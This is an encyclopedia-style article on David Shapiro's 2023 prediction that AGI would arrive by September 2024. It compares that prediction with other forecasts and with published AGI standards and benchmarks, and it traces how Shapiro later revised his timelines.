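# David Shapiro's prediction of artificial general intelligence by September 2024

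## What Shapiro predicted in 2023, and why

David Shapiro, who makes YouTube videos about artificial intelligence (AI), predicted in 2023 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive within about 18 months, by September 2024. AGI is AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks, unlike a program that can only play chess or only translate. People disagree about how wide the range has to be and which people to measure against. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, set the bar at human cognitive ability "across any task" and note that academics don't agree on what would qualify. Few public forecasts from 2023 put AGI as early as Shapiro's did.

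### Shapiro's work before the forecast

In a short autobiographical note, Shapiro describes tinkering with AI on and off since 2009, working in large-scale IT infrastructure and automation, and quitting that job in early 2023 to do AI full time. Futurati Podcast's *Could heuristic imperatives solve the AI alignment problem?* introduces Shapiro as a former engineer who became prominent through YouTube tutorials on subjects from fine-tuning ChatGPT (training it further on chosen examples) to alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people want.

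Most of this work concerned large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. By predicting one piece of text after another, a model can produce an essay, a computer program or an answer to a question. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-3 in 2020 and its successor GPT-4 in March 2023. Such a model responds to the text it is given, and by itself it keeps no record of the exchange afterwards.

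A cognitive architecture is a design that joins a language model to other parts, such as memory and planning, so that the whole system can act on its own. *Conceptual Framework for Autonomous Cognitive Entities* (2023) describes one example, a stack of layers running from abstract thinking at the top to concrete action at the bottom. It borrows the idea of layers from the OSI model, a standard way of dividing the work of a computer network.

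Shapiro wrote three books about such designs. The first, from July 2021, set out a "natural language cognitive architecture" built on GPT-3. Shapiro compared it to a philosopher locked in a library, who receives letters through a slot, looks things up, writes replies and keeps a private diary. *Natural Language Cognitive Architecture* (frankinstien, 2021), a post on a forum for AI hobbyists, describes the software's outer loop, which takes in events from the environment, and its inner loop, which reflects on those events and on its own earlier conclusions. Both loops read from and write to one database, which serves as the memory. The third book, which Shapiro announced in *[BOOK] Symphony of Thought*, extended the programme to planning, self-correction and machines that run without supervision.

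The first book also matters because Shapiro had already applied the term AGI to something that existed. The bookseller's description of Shapiro's *Natural Language Cognitive Architecture* opens with "Artificial General Intelligence has arrived." Shapiro was more careful in conversation. Posting on OpenAI's developer forum as daveshapautomator (2021), in *Coming Soon*, Shapiro pointed readers on 5 August to a new thread about the book, *Now Available*, and there anticipated the objection that the design was not a "full AGI": "yes, I know. It's a prototype." So two years before the forecast, Shapiro believed that a rough version of AGI was already running on a home-made program and a rented language model, which left much less progress to be made than if nobody had begun.

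### The date

No transcript containing Shapiro's original words has been found, and neither has a percentage or other statement of his confidence. The evidence for the September 2024 deadline is a July 2024 report by Brian Wang, a technology blogger.

March 2023 is the natural guess for when Shapiro made the forecast, based on counting back 18 months from September 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4 that month, and Shapiro had only recently gone full time. Shapiro had also posted a video titled "When AGI?" in January 2023. The title gives no date, and 18 months from January is July 2024. For a forecast of "about" 18 months, that two-month gap is too small to rule out the video as the first statement.

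It is also unclear whether Shapiro repeated the date in early 2024, though he may have. AI Masterclass' *Artificial Intelligence Masterclass*, a podcast that reposts other people's videos, lists an episode whose title includes "AGI in 7 Months!" and the name Sora. OpenAI first showed Sora, its video generator, in February 2024, seven months before September 2024. The podcast's description names Shapiro, and at least one other episode on the list is his.

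The lead is still not proof, because the podcast presents itself as a community project that spreads the work of several educators, and the entry does not name the video's maker. The entry's date, 24 April 2025, does not help either. Another episode with that date appears under 17 September 2024 in Video Highlight's *David Shapiro*, a list of videos from Shapiro's channel, so the podcast's dates show when it reposted the videos. The seven-month title fits a Shapiro video from February 2024 well, but it would also fit a video by anyone else counting down to September 2024.

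### The grounds for a short timeline

Shapiro is not known to have written an argument for September 2024 in particular. But from 2021 on, Shapiro wrote about a theory of what AGI requires, and the theory makes it easy to understand why someone who holds it would expect AGI soon.

Shapiro's argument starts from language. People can put almost anything they think, sense, remember or plan into words, and most of what they know is already in books. Shapiro concluded that a machine could approximate any intellectual task by processing text. Skills such as walking, which the brain handles below the level of conscious thought, did not count as intellectual and so did not matter for AGI. Language models process text and can reason, but Shapiro wrote in another description of the first book that they lack structure, with "no long-term memory, and no organization". By this reasoning, adding a framework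 that supplies both should produce a general intelligence.

Getting from this to a date 18 months away requires that the missing parts be few and known, and that building them be a matter of engineering. Shapiro's own posts from 2021 cast doubt on the first condition. In *Now Available*, Shapiro wrote of "numerous cognitive abilities" still to work out. These included object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight, and what Shapiro called gating, the ability to hold an action back until the right moment or to drop it. Shapiro's example of gating was thinking of a joke at a party that you had better not tell. Shapiro planned to handle some of these abilities by training the model on special datasets, such as film dialogue for conversation, but admitted that this was a "bespoke solution" for a single ability. A design that needs a separate fix for each ability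 gives no basis for a completion date while the list of abilities is still open.

The same thread also contains the best support for Shapiro's optimism. The public demonstration ran on Curie, a smaller, cheaper version of GPT-3, and Shapiro warned that Curie was "way too dumb for full AGI". If the system's quality depends that heavily on its underlying model, then switching to a much better model, such as GPT-4, improves the whole system with no extra work.

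Critics also objected to the theory itself. INFORMS (2023), the American association for operations research, published a piece in February 2023 arguing that it would be "a daunting prospect" to extend a text system like ChatGPT to several senses, a mental model of the world, cause and effect and the passage of time. The piece considered it more promising to build a system that handles those things first and add language afterwards. If that is right, Shapiro was building in the wrong order, and adding memory would not help. In 2021, frankinstien had raised a narrower complaint about the database. Shapiro's design used relational tables, which have fixed columns, but the things people say about a concept vary without limit, so linking one idea to another becomes slow and brittle. This fault is real but repairable, and the post proposes a repair.

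The most damaging comparison is with Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, who largely agreed with Shapiro. Losey's *Shane Legg's Vision* covers an interview that Legg gave in October 2023. Legg explained that language models learn in two ways: immediately, from the text in front of them, and slowly, by absorbing general patterns over trillions of words of training. People also have something in between, which lets them hear a name once and still know it the next day. Legg called this missing piece episodic memory, and it is close to the gap that Shapiro had named two years earlier. Legg was optimistic about filling it and saw no "big blockers", but he said this would take "more research and work" and put the chance of AGI by 2028, about five years away, at 50%.

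Two other arguments could have supported a forecast made in the spring of 2023, though nothing in writing ties Shapiro's date to either. The first is the pace of improvement. GPT-4 came nearly three years after GPT-3, and at that pace September 2024 would be only about halfway to the next improvement of the same size. The argument therefore works only if progress was about to speed up or GPT-4 was nearly AGI already. The second is the idea that GPT-4 was nearly AGI already, which had serious backing. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper published by Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, described GPT-4 as a preliminary and limited form of AGI. According to EBSCO's *Artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, OpenAI's own executives dismissed this and suggested that AGI was years, if not decades, away.

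Someone could also expect fast progress without predicting AGI as soon as Shapiro did. In a January 2024 blog post, Irpan (2024) attributes faster timelines to the scaling hypothesis, the idea that new abilities appear as models and their training get bigger. Irpan thought the evidence favoured this hypothesis. According to Best of AI's *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up (Again)* (2024), Irpan moved the date for a 10% chance of AGI from 2035 to 2028 but kept the date for a 50% chance at 2045.

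The other possible ground is money. Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI. *Artificial General Intelligence remains a distant dream despite LLM boom* (Clark, 2023) opens with Inflection AI, a year-old company that had just raised $1.3 billion at a valuation of $4 billion. This funding would justify an 18-month date only if a lack of money were holding AGI back and new money produced new abilities almost at once. Clark reports that cognitive scientists were objecting at the time that the excitement was sweeping aside 60 years of research on intelligence. Funding on this scale shows that many investors expected language models to be useful, which is a much weaker claim than that AGI was 18 months away.

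### How far Shapiro stood from other forecasters

Several well-known people gave dates in the same period. Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*, reported a forecast that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of DeepMind, made at a conference in May 2023. *2023 in AI predictions*, a collection on a forum where many AI forecasters write, has dozens more but doesn't include Shapiro. The table compares some of these forecasts with Shapiro's.

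| Forecaster | Made in | When | What was to arrive | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Shapiro | 2023, perhaps March | By September 2024, confidence unknown | AGI | Wang's report of July 2024 |
| Demis Hassabis | May 2023 | "Just a few years, maybe within a decade" | AGI, in the reporter's words a machine that understands the world at least as well as a human | Bove |
| Shane Legg | October 2023 | 50% by 2028 | AGI, in the writer's words equal to human intelligence in every respect | Losey |
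| Metaculus, a forecasting website, as quoted by the physicist Max Tegmark | 2023 | About 3 years | "Weak AGI" | *2023 in AI predictions* |
| Elon Musk | 2023 | Less than 3 years | AI that can write a novel as good as J.K. Rowling's or discover new physics | *2023 in AI predictions* |
| Alex Irpan | January 2024 | 10% by 2028, 50% by 2045 | AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all economically valuable work | Best of AI |
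| Ted Sanders | 2023 | Under 1% by 2043 | "Transformative AGI" | *2023 in AI predictions* |

Some of these forecasts limit the probability that the forecaster could have given to Shapiro's date. Irpan gave AGI a 10% chance by 2028, which implies at most 10% by September 2024, so he and Shapiro clearly disagree, provided they mean the same thing by AGI. Legg's 50% is a looser limit that allows some chance of arrival in 2024, but he also expected not to be surprised if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2028. Musk's "less than 3 years" does not strictly exclude 18 months, and neither does Hassabis's range, which is so wide that almost any date before 2033 would fit.

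The Metaculus figure is the closest to Shapiro's but the least comparable, because "weak" AGI is a lower bar than the one Legg or Hassabis had in mind. Even so, the site's forecasters put it about twice as far away as Shapiro put AGI. Tegmark stressed how fast the estimate had fallen, from 20 years to 3 in 18 months. This helps explain why a date in 2024 could sound reasonable to an audience in 2023. Everybody's estimates were getting shorter, and a viewer who expected the trend to continue might have thought Shapiro was merely early. In the same collection, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general shift as one from "30-50 years" to "3-5 years", and Shapiro's figure was half the low end of that new range.

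The collection leans towards short timelines, as one reader complained in the comments, so Shapiro's date was early even by the standards of people who expected AGI soon. But the forecasters were not all predicting the same event. One contributor, who writes as "the gears to ascension", assumed in a prediction for the year to March 2024 that researchers already had "a weak AGI" to work with. The economist Robin Hanson answered "Centuries" when asked how long it would be before AI eclipsed people at almost all tasks.

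## What counted as AGI, and whether it existed in September 2024

No definition of AGI from Shapiro's 2023 forecast has been found. Dylan Curious Newsletter (2023) reported the claim at the time as "possibilities of AGI being actualized within 18 months" and linked it to a Morgan Stanley report, but did not explain what Shapiro meant by the term. AI Masterclass lists a video called "'AGI within 18 months' explained with a boatload of papers and projects", which may define the term, but no transcript has been found.

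### What Shapiro meant by AGI

Shapiro's only written definition of AGI dates from July 2021, in his book on natural language cognitive architecture. He started from what he saw as the prevailing view, that AGI can understand or learn any intellectual task that a person can. He then set two "goalposts". The first was spontaneous learning, meaning that the system must learn from experience as it happens, without anyone stepping in to teach it. The second was creation, meaning new and valuable intellectual work. For example, an AGI should be able to learn any game, and also to design, code and test one. It need not know everything at the start, as long as it could learn anything in time.

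How hard Shapiro's standard is to meet depends on what counts as learning. His prototype saved its conclusions in a database and looked them up later. If that is enough, he had roughly met his own standard in 2021, and the bookseller's description of his book calls the design "the first functional AGI". The prototype did not come close to meeting the standard if learning means getting better at unfamiliar tasks in general.

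In 2023 Shapiro expected AGI in 18 months, so he must have thought it didn't exist yet and required more of it than the 2021 description had claimed. That description was a blurb written to sell a book, so the change in his standard for AGI may be smaller than it looks. Without his words from 2023 and 2024, it is impossible to tell whether his standard changed again before the deadline.

A forecast needs resolution criteria, conditions fixed in advance that decide whether it came true. Without them, Shapiro could choose an easy definition after seeing the result, and his critics could choose a hard one. Smaller questions also stay open, such as whether an unreleased laboratory system would count. The best substitute is to apply standards that others had already published.

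### Four standards

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a demanding test, because a system has to work on its own and do better than people, not just match them. The charter doesn't specify whether "most" is measured by hours, wages or number of jobs, and it makes no exception for physical work.

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a finer scale in *Position* (2023), usually known as "Levels of AGI". They wanted a definition based on what a system can do rather than how it works. They excluded consciousness, for instance, because scientists have no agreed way to test a machine for it. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes Morris calling the result "a very practical, empirical definition".

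The scale has two dimensions. Generality separates systems built for one clear task from systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance runs from level 0, no AI, to level 5, better than every human:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1, emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2, competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
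| 3, expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4, virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5, superhuman | Better than all people |

"Skilled" means having the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. A competent AGI must reach the median for skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. "Competent" is the natural level to compare with what people usually call human-level AI, and in 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that no general system had reached it. *Researchers propose a taxonomy for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* reports that they put ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 at level 1 but allowed that these models might reach level 2 on some tasks. The scheme's weakness is that it has no list of tasks, so nobody can check whether a system has passed "most" of them.

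Metaculus went the other way and wrote a checklist. For its question on "weakly general" AI, a single system must do four things:

- pass a text-only Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, hard enough to have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an old chatbot contest;
- score at least 90% on a tough set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which common sense decides what a pronoun refers to;
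- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be unified, for example by being able to explain its exam answers, so that nobody can pass by combining four specialist programs. These criteria are easy to check but a bit arbitrary, since a model could transform office work and still fail because of one 1984 video game.

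By the loosest standard, GPT-4 was already a weak AGI in March 2023. The software designer Andy Matuschak called it "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because, in his view, it does most short intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated teenager. Microsoft's "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" took nearly the same view. Brookings' *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?* reports that the Microsoft researchers were impressed that GPT-4 could handle new and difficult problems in fields from law to medicine without special prompting. It also quotes Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, who saw the Microsoft paper as a big company borrowing the format of research.

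Matuschak's use of the words is reasonable, but it would make Shapiro's forecast almost uninformative about the next year and a half, because the forecast could hardly have turned out wrong. If Shapiro made the prediction in March 2023 or later, AGI in this sense already existed or was days away, so it was certain to arrive within 18 months. If he first made it in January, OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4 and was preparing to release it.

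### What the systems of September 2024 could do

Three public models led the field at the deadline. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024, Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, and OpenAI had released o1-preview on 12 September. o1-preview was a reasoning model, trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. It could try an approach, detect a mistake and start again, and it did better the longer it worked.

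On hard problems with clear answers, the improvement was large. OpenAI (2024), in *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, gave these results for single attempts:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians | 9% | 45% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 51% | 73% |
| Codeforces, competitive programming | 11th percentile | 62nd percentile |

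Experts with doctorates scored about 70% on the science questions, so o1-preview narrowly beat them in their own fields. It also outranked more than half of the human competitors in programming, which is level 2 performance on that one task. But in the same post, OpenAI reported that people did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o for some ordinary writing tasks. Most of the gain was in areas where a model can check its steps, and a general intelligence also has to be good in other areas.

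The Fields Medal-winning mathematician Terence Tao tried o1 that month on problems closer to research. In one test, he gave the model a vague description of a mathematical situation, and it correctly identified the theorem that applied, which earlier models had failed to do. It also solved a harder problem in complex analysis, but only after many hints. It did not find the key ideas by itself and made some serious mistakes. Tao compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student, or more exactly a "static simulation" of one.

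A mediocre graduate student in mathematics knows far more mathematics than nearly everyone else, so Tao's comparison is less of a put-down than people who quote it usually suggest. He also thought one or two further rounds of improvement might produce a competent student. His word "static" is more damaging to the claim that the model was AGI, because the model could use a hint within a conversation but did not carry the lesson over to the next one, whereas a real student needs fewer hints after a few months.

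AI systems did worse on tests of longer tasks. Most of these tests came out in the months after the deadline and used an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October, so if anything they overstate what the systems available in September could do.

- **Fixing software.** SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Anthropic reported that the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% and the October version 49%.
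- **Using a computer.** On OSWorld, a test of everyday tasks on an ordinary desktop, the October version scored 15% when working from screenshots. People score about 72%.
- **Office work.** Xu and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built a simulated software firm with 175 tasks in areas such as programming, administration and finance. The best agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24% without help. GPT-4o completed about 9%.
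- **AI research.** Wijk and colleagues (2024), in *RE-Bench*, set human experts and AI agents the same machine-learning problems. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. With eight hours the people were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents.

The last result helps explain why sensible people disagreed so much about these models. Anyone who used them for an hour at a time saw that they could outdo an expert. But most jobs take longer than an afternoon, and on those the models fell behind experts because they gained less from extra time.

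### Whether ARC-AGI tests for AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI, a well-known benchmark, in 2019 as a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy, and memorising answers doesn't help much because each puzzle has its own rule.

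Chollet and Mike Knoop launched a $1 million prize for the benchmark in June 2024. In a Dwarkesh Podcast interview for the launch (*Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*), Chollet said that people who expect language models to become AGI are "confusing skill and intelligence". On this view, skill is being good at a practised task and can come from huge amounts of training data, while intelligence is how efficiently you learn new skills.

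Shapiro objected within weeks. He called the challenge unimpressive and "not actually a test for AGI" in the title of a video, which is dated 4 July 2024 in the episode list of Artificial Intelligence Masterclass. No transcript has been found, so his reasons are unknown.

The headline claim is partly right, and the benchmark's makers agree with that part. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025) quotes the foundation behind the prize, whose stated aim is to build tests that "highlight the gap between what's easy for humans and hard for AI". Passing such a test shows that one gap has closed, but others may remain. Chollet held to this view in December 2024, when an early version of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, scored 76% on the original puzzles. He wrote that it was not AGI because it still failed some very easy tasks. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in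 2025 scored 3% on a harder second set of puzzles, against 60% for the average person. Later models have scored far higher on that set.

A low score on ARC-AGI is more informative than a high one, though, because a system that can learn any intellectual task should manage puzzles that ordinary people solve without training. The day after o1-preview came out, ARC Prize reported that it had solved 21% of the public evaluation puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same score and GPT-4o had 9%. The extra reasoning that had helped o1-preview so much in competition mathematics only brought it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered far faster. Shapiro's objection also fits poorly with his own definition, because the ability to learn unfamiliar things unaided was one of his two goalposts in 2021, and ARC-AGI was one of the few tests that tried to measure anything like it.

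### The verdict at the deadline

| Standard | o1-preview | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | No | No | No | Agents failed most simulated office tasks |
| Levels of AGI, "competent" | No, but arguable | No | No | Weak learning of new skills |
| Metaculus "weak AGI" | No | No | No | No qualifying run of *Montezuma's Revenge* |
| GPT-4 was already AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes | All three roughly matched or beat GPT-4 |
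| Shapiro's 2021 goalposts, read strictly | No | No | No | No lasting learning from experience |

AI systems most clearly failed to meet the charter's definition of AGI. It requires autonomy, which the agent tests measure, and a system that completes a quarter of its office tasks does not outperform human workers.

Whether o1-preview was "Competent" AGI is the hardest case to decide. The Levels framework rates autonomy on a separate scale, so a defender of o1-preview could set aside the agent tests and point to the exam results, where the model beat the median skilled adult. But the framework also includes learning new skills among the tasks of a general system, and the ARC-AGI scores and Tao's "static" student count against o1-preview on that point. Huang, in *If Her Era Has Arrived, What Is Next?*, a 2025 student essay from ESSEC Business School, still put GPT-4o at the "emerging" level.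 Huang's main argument is that such models lack bodies, consciousness and practical know-how. Much of that argument doesn't affect the level, because Morris and colleagues deliberately left consciousness out of their definition and did not require physical skills.

In 2023, GPT-4 came near to meeting two of the four conditions on the Metaculus checklist. OpenAI reported that it scored 87.5% on a set of Winograd schemas and 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics, though outsiders could not check how many old exams were in its training data. The video game was the main obstacle. At launch, o1-preview could not take images as input, so it could not meet the game or exam conditions.

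Few observers at the time thought that AGI had arrived. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* reports that "virtually all pundits" agreed in 2024 that it had not. The chapter is from a book by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who had reason to look for allies because he had argued in 2023, with the computer scientist Peter Norvig, that AGI was already here. Even Thompson (2024), writing in *The Memo*, a newsletter that celebrated o1's score on an IQ-style test, put its running countdown to AGI at 81% on 1 October, the day after the deadline.

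Some people disagreed, including Vahid Kazemi, who worked at OpenAI and wrote in December 2024 that the company had already achieved AGI and that o1 made this even clearer. Kazemi's standard was "better than most humans at most tasks". This is much easier to meet than a comparison with skilled adults, because it counts the many people who have never studied law or written a program. If Shapiro had stated that standard in 2023, he would have a decent case that his forecast was correct. He is not known to have done so, and the forecast was wrong by the stricter published standards.

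### Scoring the miss

Forecasters often grade predictions with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst. Shapiro's confidence is unknown, so the figures below are only illustrations.

| Stated probability of AGI by the deadline | Score if it did not arrive | Score if it did |
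|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily and rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is q and you state p, your average score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). You can't control the second term, and the first is smallest when you state exactly what you believe.

Irpan's estimate of at most 10% by this date would have earned a Brier score of 0.01 or lower under the stricter standards. But the definition of AGI affects the score more than the forecaster's confidence does. A 90% forecast scores 0.81 under the charter's definition and 0.01 under Matuschak's view, a difference of 0.80. Raising the forecast from 50% to 90% adds only 0.56 to the score on a miss.

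A bad score on one question is also weak evidence about the forecaster. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together. When a calibrated forecaster calls events 90% likely, about 90% of them happen and about one in ten doesn't. If an overconfident forecaster's 90% claims come true only half the time, a single miss is five times as likely from that forecaster as from the calibrated one, which is a reason for some suspicion but far from proof. At a stated 50%, a miss is no evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated forecaster misses half of those. To judge Shapiro's calibration, you would need a few dozen of his forecasts, each with a probability and a definition written down beforehand.

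## How Shapiro revised the forecast, and how others responded

Named and dated reactions from 2023 are scarce. The Dylan Curious newsletter only passed the forecast on to its readers.

The clearest response from an identifiable follower is Polyweb's *The END of Human Jobs?*, an undated newsletter that introduces a podcast interview with Shapiro. The host, Sara, was a long-time fan of his YouTube channel and praised his "pragmatic, well-researched vision" of a world in which AGI makes most human labor obsolete. The newsletter covers universal basic income, worker-owned stakes in AI companies and machine sentience, but not the September 2024 forecast. Sara, at least, was drawn to his ideas about what would happen after AGI arrived, and a missed date does little to weaken their appeal.

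### The slowdown videos of mid-2024

Shapiro became more cautious before the deadline. He posted "AI progress SLOWING DOWN!" on 17 June 2024, "AI is Slowing Down!" on 8 July, and a set of year-by-year predictions for 2024 to 2030 on 29 July. No transcript of any of the three has surfaced, and there is enough other evidence to reconstruct the argument of only the 8 July video.

That argument was mainly about money. A viewer who blogged about the video the same day, in *AI is Slowing Down! What does this mean?* (2024), took it to mean that each new version of an AI model costs ten times as much to train as the last, which slows progress. Beyond Bots' *AI's Slowdown*, a newsletter by Mark Kashef, summarized the video without naming Shapiro and drew two further points from it, that machine and human intelligence may be fundamentally different and that echo chambers may form as the hype subsides.

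To put the cost argument in numbers, suppose each generation costs ten times as much as the last and a laboratory's budget grows by a factor of g every year. The wait between generations is then log 10 / log g years, which is about two years if the budget triples annually and more than three if it only doubles. Progress slows as soon as investors stop raising their spending at the old rate. But this assumes that models only get better by getting bigger. Two months after the video, OpenAI released o1-preview, which improved by learning to reason and by working longer on each answer.

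The blogger also wrote that Shapiro had moved his forecast of "massive societal change" from about 2025 to 2027-2030. Brian Wang, whose July 2024 report is the evidence for the original deadline, similarly wrote that Shapiro had moved his forecast of large job losses from 2025-2026 to 2027-2030. Wang thought Shapiro had overcorrected, but Wang had rival forecasts, so he was not a neutral judge. The blogger was more relieved than annoyed, because a delay "gives a chance for safety to catch up".

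Both accounts concern AI's effects on society, not the arrival of AGI. Job losses could come later because AGI arrives later, or because employers take longer to adopt it. Shapiro's reason suggests the first explanation, since training costs slow the development of models and have little to do with how quickly employers adopt them. By that logic, he should also have moved the September 2024 date for AGI, but he doesn't withdraw it in either account.

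Wang's criticism has turned out about half right. Shapiro did overcorrect on the models, since AI progress sped up around 2024 and stayed on the faster trend, as Todd (2026) explains in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, a review of recent forecasts. But his revision on jobs was an improvement. Todd found no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026, so the original window of 2025-2026 was almost certainly too early, and the later window has not started yet.

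### Around the deadline

In the last weeks before the deadline, Shapiro was already discussing what would come after AGI. Artificial Intelligence Masterclass lists a video from 2 September titled "From AGI to ASI? 45% say it'll take YEARS!", where ASI means artificial superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. A video two days later covered milestones that Shapiro expected over the next 20 years.

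Shapiro gave no known probability for his AGI forecast, but he did give explicit probabilities on other questions. On 21 August he published an estimate of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe. *Personal Learnings*, a reader's annotated index of Shapiro's newsletters, describes the method. Shapiro split the risk into four conditions: superintelligence arrives soon, acts as an agent, escapes control and is hostile. He polled his audience on them and multiplied the results to get 12.7%. His own estimates gave only 1.9%. The polling was rough, but it produced a specific figure that people could dispute.

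OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September, and Shapiro responded with two videos the next day, one of them a 90-minute livestream. Video Highlight lists two more. In the title of the 15 September video, he called the model "As useful as a GOOD grad student" and better than people at many tasks, though not all. In the title of the 17 September video, he wrote "AGI is Almost Here!" and asked what was left to do and how people should prepare.

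The arguments in these videos are unknown, but their headlines place AGI in the future, with 13 days of September left. "Almost" could be a claim that the forecast had nearly come true or a tacit admission that the date would slip. On 28 September Shapiro published a newsletter called "Post-AGI Economics II", about collective ownership once machines have made human labor uneconomical. No statement from those weeks has turned up in which he acknowledges the deadline or admits missing it.

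By November he had apparently changed his test for AGI. In *AI and the End of Jobs* (2024), a talk dated 19 November, Shapiro argued that AI had already reached AGI "in a functional sense", according to the summary on the site that hosts it. According to the same summary, he also criticized AI for its lack of persistent memory. This is an odd combination, because he had spent three books trying to add memory to AI.

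No model released in the nine weeks between the claims that AGI was "almost here" and "already reached" was an advance on the scale of o1-preview. The change more likely reflects a lower standard for AGI. If AGI in the functional sense had arrived by November, it had probably arrived by September, which would make the 2023 forecast correct. Shapiro is not known to have drawn that conclusion, and the talk may not have mentioned the forecast.

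### Shapiro's position in 2025 and 2026

On 30 December 2024, soon after OpenAI announced o3, Shapiro wrote in *Epistemic Tribes*, a section of his Substack newsletter, that many people were accepting that AGI was "here (or imminent)" while others moved the goalposts. The words "or imminent" leave open whether AGI had arrived, and a forecast with a deadline can't be judged without settling that.

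A month later, Shapiro again placed AGI in the future. Video Highlight lists a video from 29 January 2025 called "Why Every Phone Will Have AGI by 2026 - DeepSeek R1 Proves It's Coming!" DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. The title gave a second date for AGI and made a bolder claim than the first prediction. The next video, from 1 February, dropped the previous summer's slowdown and was called "The Acceleration Is Still Accelerating: Why Every AI Prediction Was Too Conservative (even mine)". According to Video Highlight's machine-made summary, Shapiro said that current methods might lead "through AGI" to superintelligence, and that people might drop out of AI research altogether within one to three years.

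Shapiro then shifted his main prediction to superintelligence. In an undated video, apparently from 2025, he predicted fully autonomous superintelligence by 2027. Despite the confident title, Video Highlight's summary, *The Acceleration is LOCKED IN! ASI Will be Fully AUTONOMOUS by 2027!*, describes the date as an aspiration that may not be feasible. The summary also includes a prediction that AI would saturate all intelligence benchmarks by late 2026, meaning that scores would get too close to the maximum for the tests to be useful. That is a broad claim, but AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by September 2026, so this prediction was much closer to the truth than the AGI date.

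Shapiro's most explicit forecasting from this period concerns how long AI can work alone. METR, a research organization, measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's own estimate was that this length doubled every seven months. Shapiro (2025), in *Cognitive Hyper-Abundance is Coming*, gave the data to OpenAI's GPT-5-Pro and asked it for a curve that rises faster than an exponential. The result was

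log y = a + b(t − t₀) + c(t − t₀)²

where y is the task length and t the date. If c is zero, this is ordinary exponential growth. If c is positive, the doubling time keeps shrinking. GPT-5-Pro found a positive c and called the trend "decisively super-exponential".

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the model chose between only two formulas, both meant for super-exponential growth, as Shapiro had requested. The fit used 27 data points, and the post gives no margin of error for c. Shapiro also tried other chatbots, and their projections for 2035 ran from 1.5 million minutes of autonomous work to 49 quadrillion, a ratio of more than 30 billion. That is too wide a range to support a date. To his credit, Shapiro published the disagreement and called much of the rest "guesswork". He concluded that if the trends continued, AI developers would have effectively solved machine autonomy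 within a decade.

Shapiro revised his forecast again five weeks later. In August, he had expected AI to have even odds of completing a 1,800-hour task, about a year of full-time work, by the start of 2029. In September, *AI Slow vs. Fast Takeoff, Defined* (2025) raised the task length to nearly 60,000 hours, 33 times as long, and moved the date up to the middle of 2028. Both posts base their forecasts on METR's data.

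The September post also contains his fullest later comment on AGI itself. Shapiro called it "more of a mental archetype than anything technical" and complained that ten people would give ten definitions. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to his own forecast. If AGI has no technical meaning, nobody could have known in 2023 what he was predicting for September 2024. He also said that "no one will ever concede they were wrong or update their beliefs", and that people leave the field once the topic has moved on.

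This description of Shapiro is half true. He has publicly changed his mind several times. He lowered his estimate of catastrophic risk, and *Personal Learnings* describes an April 2025 essay on why he left the AI safety movement. But no concession on the AGI date has turned up, and by the time of this post his own work had largely moved on to other topics.

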